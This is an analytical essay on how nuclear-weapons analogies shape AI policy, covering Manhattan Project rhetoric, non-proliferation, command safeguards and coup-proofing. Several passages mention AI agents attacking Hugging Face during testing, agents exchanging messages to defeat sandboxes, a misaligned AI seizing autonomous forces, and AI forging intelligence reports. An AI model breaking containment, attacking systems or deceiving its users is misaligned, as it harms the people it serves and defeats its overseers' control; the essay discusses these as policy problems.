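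A government can partly protect itself by allowing for forgery. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and then sees a report of warheads on the move. Such a report would appear half the time if the rival were preparing and 5 per cent of the time if it were not, so the chance of an attack rises to about 34 per cent. If the government also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody would forge such a report in either case, the figure rises only to about 12 per cent. In the earlier model of a first strike, a nervous state attacked when it put the chance of an attack by its rival at 14 per cent, so allowing for forgery would stop it, but would also lead it to give less weight to a genuine warning.

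An AI adviser that uses public information, as the chatbot did in the case of the Chinese ship, might also accept another AI's forgeries and repeat them in an official-looking report. Intelligence agencies could reduce this danger by marking which conclusions came from AI and requiring a person to check the original evidence before anyone acts on them. CNN found no single standard for such checks across the US military and intelligence agencies.

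## Do nuclear comparisons lead AI policy astray?

The nuclear comparison also affects decisions that governments make long before any crisis, such as how fast to build AI and who should control it. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race for advanced AI and acquire it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites both as signs of how common the comparison has become and argues that it is misdirecting AI policy.

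People who want to restrain AI also use the comparison. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations.

### Lessons of the Manhattan Project

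Gibbons thinks the US government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to beat China would leave it with less of both.

Gibbons also compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds this comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much power. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when other people use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A government that thinks of a release as a launch may watch the release decision closely and neglect what happens afterwards.

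The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects that historical analogies tend to console people because they come with a reassuring ending. In the Cold War analogy, the superpowers managed the arms race and the West won. That is a fair criticism of the US Energy Department, which posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports. But the history consoles only people who don't know about incidents like the test tape at NORAD and the rigged missiles at Malmstrom.

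Even the Manhattan Project offers lessons against racing. According to an essay in Common Dreams, the project's scientists justified their work by the need to build a bomb before Nazi Germany did, although that threat had largely subsided by the time the project was well under way. Toby Ord drew another lesson from Soviet spying on the project, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies. Some proposals would leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas would leak so quickly that rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for that work.

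It is hard to tell how much the comparison itself affects policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws on the same arms race and concludes that the United States and China need a new détente based on AI arms control. Ferguson also quotes President Trump, who postponed an order on reviewing AI models in May 2026 because it might get in the way of America's lead over China. A president with that aim could race China without using the Manhattan Project as a model, though the name may help to win money and public support.

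Experts can profit from the comparison too. According to a review, Benjamin Wilson argues in *Strange Stability* (2026) that Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. AI companies have a similar interest in seeming vital to national security. That is a reason to check their claims about AI's dangers, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

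### Where the borrowed policies fail

The US government controlled the Manhattan Project and hired companies such as Chrysler and DuPont as contractors. The White House has compared that project with its Genesis Mission, which combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies. An essay in the South China Morning Post argues that the state has gone from owner to "a mere tenant". Tooze adds, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), that today's AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Private development therefore undermines the idea of a government crash programme. Washington would have to take over the leading companies or depend on them, and if it depended on them, it would lack the control it had in 1942 while acting with the same urgency.

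Non-proliferation is hard to apply to AI because civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept access to peaceful nuclear technology. This bargain works because a country can have nuclear power stations without having bombs. An AI model that writes software for hospitals may also be able to write it for missiles, so a country denied the dangerous abilities loses many useful ones and has more reason to build its own model. The norm against using nuclear weapons is also hard to apply to AI. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but people use AI every day, so a norm of non-use could cover only particular uses, such as deciding on a nuclear launch.

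Trained models are easy to copy, which undermines policies that work by guarding a scarce material. The amount of uranium a thief steals limits how many bombs it can make, but a stolen model can be copied and given to everyone. If ten organisations hold such a model and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is about 79 per cent, and a single leak may be enough to defeat the policy. Controls on chips still help, because a thief needs chips to run the model on a large scale. But Hatz reports that even researchers who favour such controls admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium, since they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

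The physicists at Los Alamos knew they had succeeded when their test device exploded in July 1945. Gradual progress in AI may never provide such a clear moment, which makes it hard to tell when a programme to "acquire" AGI has finished and weakens plans that rely on a shock to bring governments together. Hatz writes that the bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Since the bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement on international control, a series of slightly better AI models is unlikely to do so.

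AI's spread through the economy weakens the case for putting one specialised agency in charge. Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. An aviation regulator knows more about autopilots than an AI version of the IAEA would, and a medical regulator knows more about diagnosis. However, sector rules can miss dangers that appear before a model is used in any sector. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when no aviation or medical regulator would have had a reason to look. Governments may therefore need both sector rules and a body that oversees the few developers of the most capable models.

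### War or winter?

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, accepts the nuclear comparison but argues that harm from AI resembles a nuclear winter more than a nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, even in countries that nobody had bombed. The paper describes a similar chain of effects from AI-powered disinformation that spreads distrust, algorithms that polarise people, and fake media that weaken their shared sense of reality. It warns that treating AI as a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

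The choice of comparison matters because it affects which dangers governments watch for. Suppose AI weakens a society's ability to govern itself by 3 per cent a year. After twenty years, only 54 per cent of that ability would be left, though no single year would have looked like an emergency. A government waiting for an attack would do nothing, and threats of retaliation would not help because there would be no attacker to deter.

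The argument is convincing about the harms CISAC lists, and it also fits the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It works less well for fast accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Slow damage can also make a sudden crisis worse, because a public that has learned to distrust everything it sees may ignore a genuine warning.

### Borrowing one part at a time

Some writers defend the comparison as a whole. Chakravorti (2026) prefers it to comparisons with electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because AI and nuclear weapons both bring systemic risks and a need for coordination, and both began with brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Rehman's argument is harder to dismiss. He writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that no other part of strategic studies deals as fully with mutual vulnerability and escalation. Someone who rejects nuclear theory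 entirely still has to explain how two frightened governments might go to war over AI without intending to, and would probably reinvent much of Schelling's work.

Hatz defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives analysts terms for describing rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, because analysts can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead.

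This is a good defence of scholarship, but it doesn't fully answer Gibbons, who is worried about governments. An official who says "Manhattan Project 2" doesn't spend a chapter on the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, as a scholar can. Hatz also selected studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the sample was unlikely to include writers who found that history useless.

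Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, shows how to borrow a single part. In today's armed forces, an illegal order or a hacked message has to pass through many officers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse to act on it. If autonomous weapons replace these people, one hacker, coup plotter or misaligned AI could turn much of the force against its own country. Nuclear states already had to deal with overwhelming force in the hands of a few people, and Torges recommends three kinds of safeguard that they developed:

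- **Integrity of command** means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which codes can help to verify.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach.
- **Soundness of command** puts a check on the person at the top, for example by requiring a second person's consent.

Commanders will probably want the first two because these protect their own control, but Torges expects many to resist the third. American nuclear practice is a poor model for the third, since the president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in that decision.

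This borrowing from nuclear strategy depends only on the similarity that a few people control a great deal of force. It doesn't matter here that companies develop AI or that AI has civilian uses. Copying software does matter for containment, because a thousand drones with the same software may share a flaw. Dividing them into ten equal groups, each with different software, would limit a flaw in one group's software to a hundred drones.

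Nuclear power is sometimes a better source of ideas for AI policy than nuclear weapons, because private companies run many power stations. Ferguson notes that after the accident at Three Mile Island, every American nuclear utility joined an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Hatz describes proposals to adopt another nuclear safety practice by requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. This would be harder for AI because nobody can yet reliably measure some of those risks, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

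These are domestic policies, and LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. By mid-2026, the United States had made little progress on domestic governance. According to Ferguson, the White House asked Congress in March not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and in June the president signed an order inviting some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Domestic work need not delay preparation for international agreements. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) recommends starting technical work on verification now, even if a treaty seems unlikely.

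### Looking beyond nuclear history

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to start from the problems that AI raises instead of from nuclear weapons. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, their RAND paper, names two things that people need in order to benefit from AI. One is a way for humans and AI to coexist in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough to make that coexistence possible. The two depend on each other, so a government can't deal with its rivals now and leave the AI itself until later.

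The paper also looks for common ground between Washington and Beijing. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University, was struck by the paper's claim that both governments want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shared interest is plausible, but it may not lead to cooperation. An American official may think the United States is most likely to lose its self-determination to China's AGI, a Chinese official may think the same about China and American AGI, and both may decide to race. The shared interest is strongest if both governments also fear that people could lose control of AI altogether.

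Another RAND essay, *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy*, stresses that there may be little time to adapt. According to the summary in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, the United States and its rivals may have to build parts of a security architecture in advance to preserve a freedom of action that was taken for granted in the nuclear era. The superpowers had 23 years between the first Soviet bomb test and their 1972 agreements to limit nuclear arms, and could correct some of their mistakes in that time.

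In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, also from RAND, Cibralic (2026) asks what leaders owe to foreigners. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but AI that could cause grave harm anywhere also creates duties to everyone. Cibralic proposes that leaders first rule out strategies with catastrophic and irreversible risks, and favour their own citizens only when choosing among the rest. This is hard to apply when every strategy is dangerous. Suppose racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and holding back carries 12 per cent because a rival races anyway. A rule that forbids any risk above 10 per cent would rule out both, even though the government has to choose one.

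Several AI leaders have put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) asks whether international relations theory can help. Gunitsky warns that these figures, unlike lottery odds, express personal confidence, because there are no past cases to count.

Gunitsky starts from the work of Nathan Sears, who thought that threats to the whole species had created "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. Sears proposed "existential security", the protection of humanity as a whole, alongside national security, and argued that treating such threats as national security matters can make them worse. An AI race is an example, since each country's attempt to protect itself may increase the danger to all.

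Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, objects that many researchers in this field assume existential security is attainable and good. A government could use the survival of humanity to justify almost any emergency power, or a permanent monopoly on AI. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* is more hopeful. It argues that several leading theories of international relations predict that humanity will eventually unite under a system able to settle disputes, which would reduce the risk of extinction. But the prediction holds only if nothing wipes out humanity first, so it offers little help with an AI race that could be over in a few years.

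Gunitsky doubts that deterrence theory applies to the AI itself and turns to the study of how civilians control armies. An army strong enough to defend a country can also seize it. In one standard theory, soldiers obey when they expect disobedience to be detected and punished. Gunitsky also doubts that the agents in the Hugging Face case expected punishment, so this theory may fit AI no better than deterrence does.

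Coup-proofing is a closer match because it limits what soldiers can do, regardless of what they expect. Rulers who fear their own armies promote loyal officers over able ones, divide command and restrict communication between units. Gunitsky compares this to the sandboxes that AI developers use. But sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents began exchanging messages, much as officers planning a coup would.

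Coup-proofing also makes an army worse at fighting other countries. A ruler accepts this if a coup seems more likely than an invasion. A government that restricts its own AI faces a similar choice, and will be more tempted to loosen those restrictions the more it fears a rival's AI.
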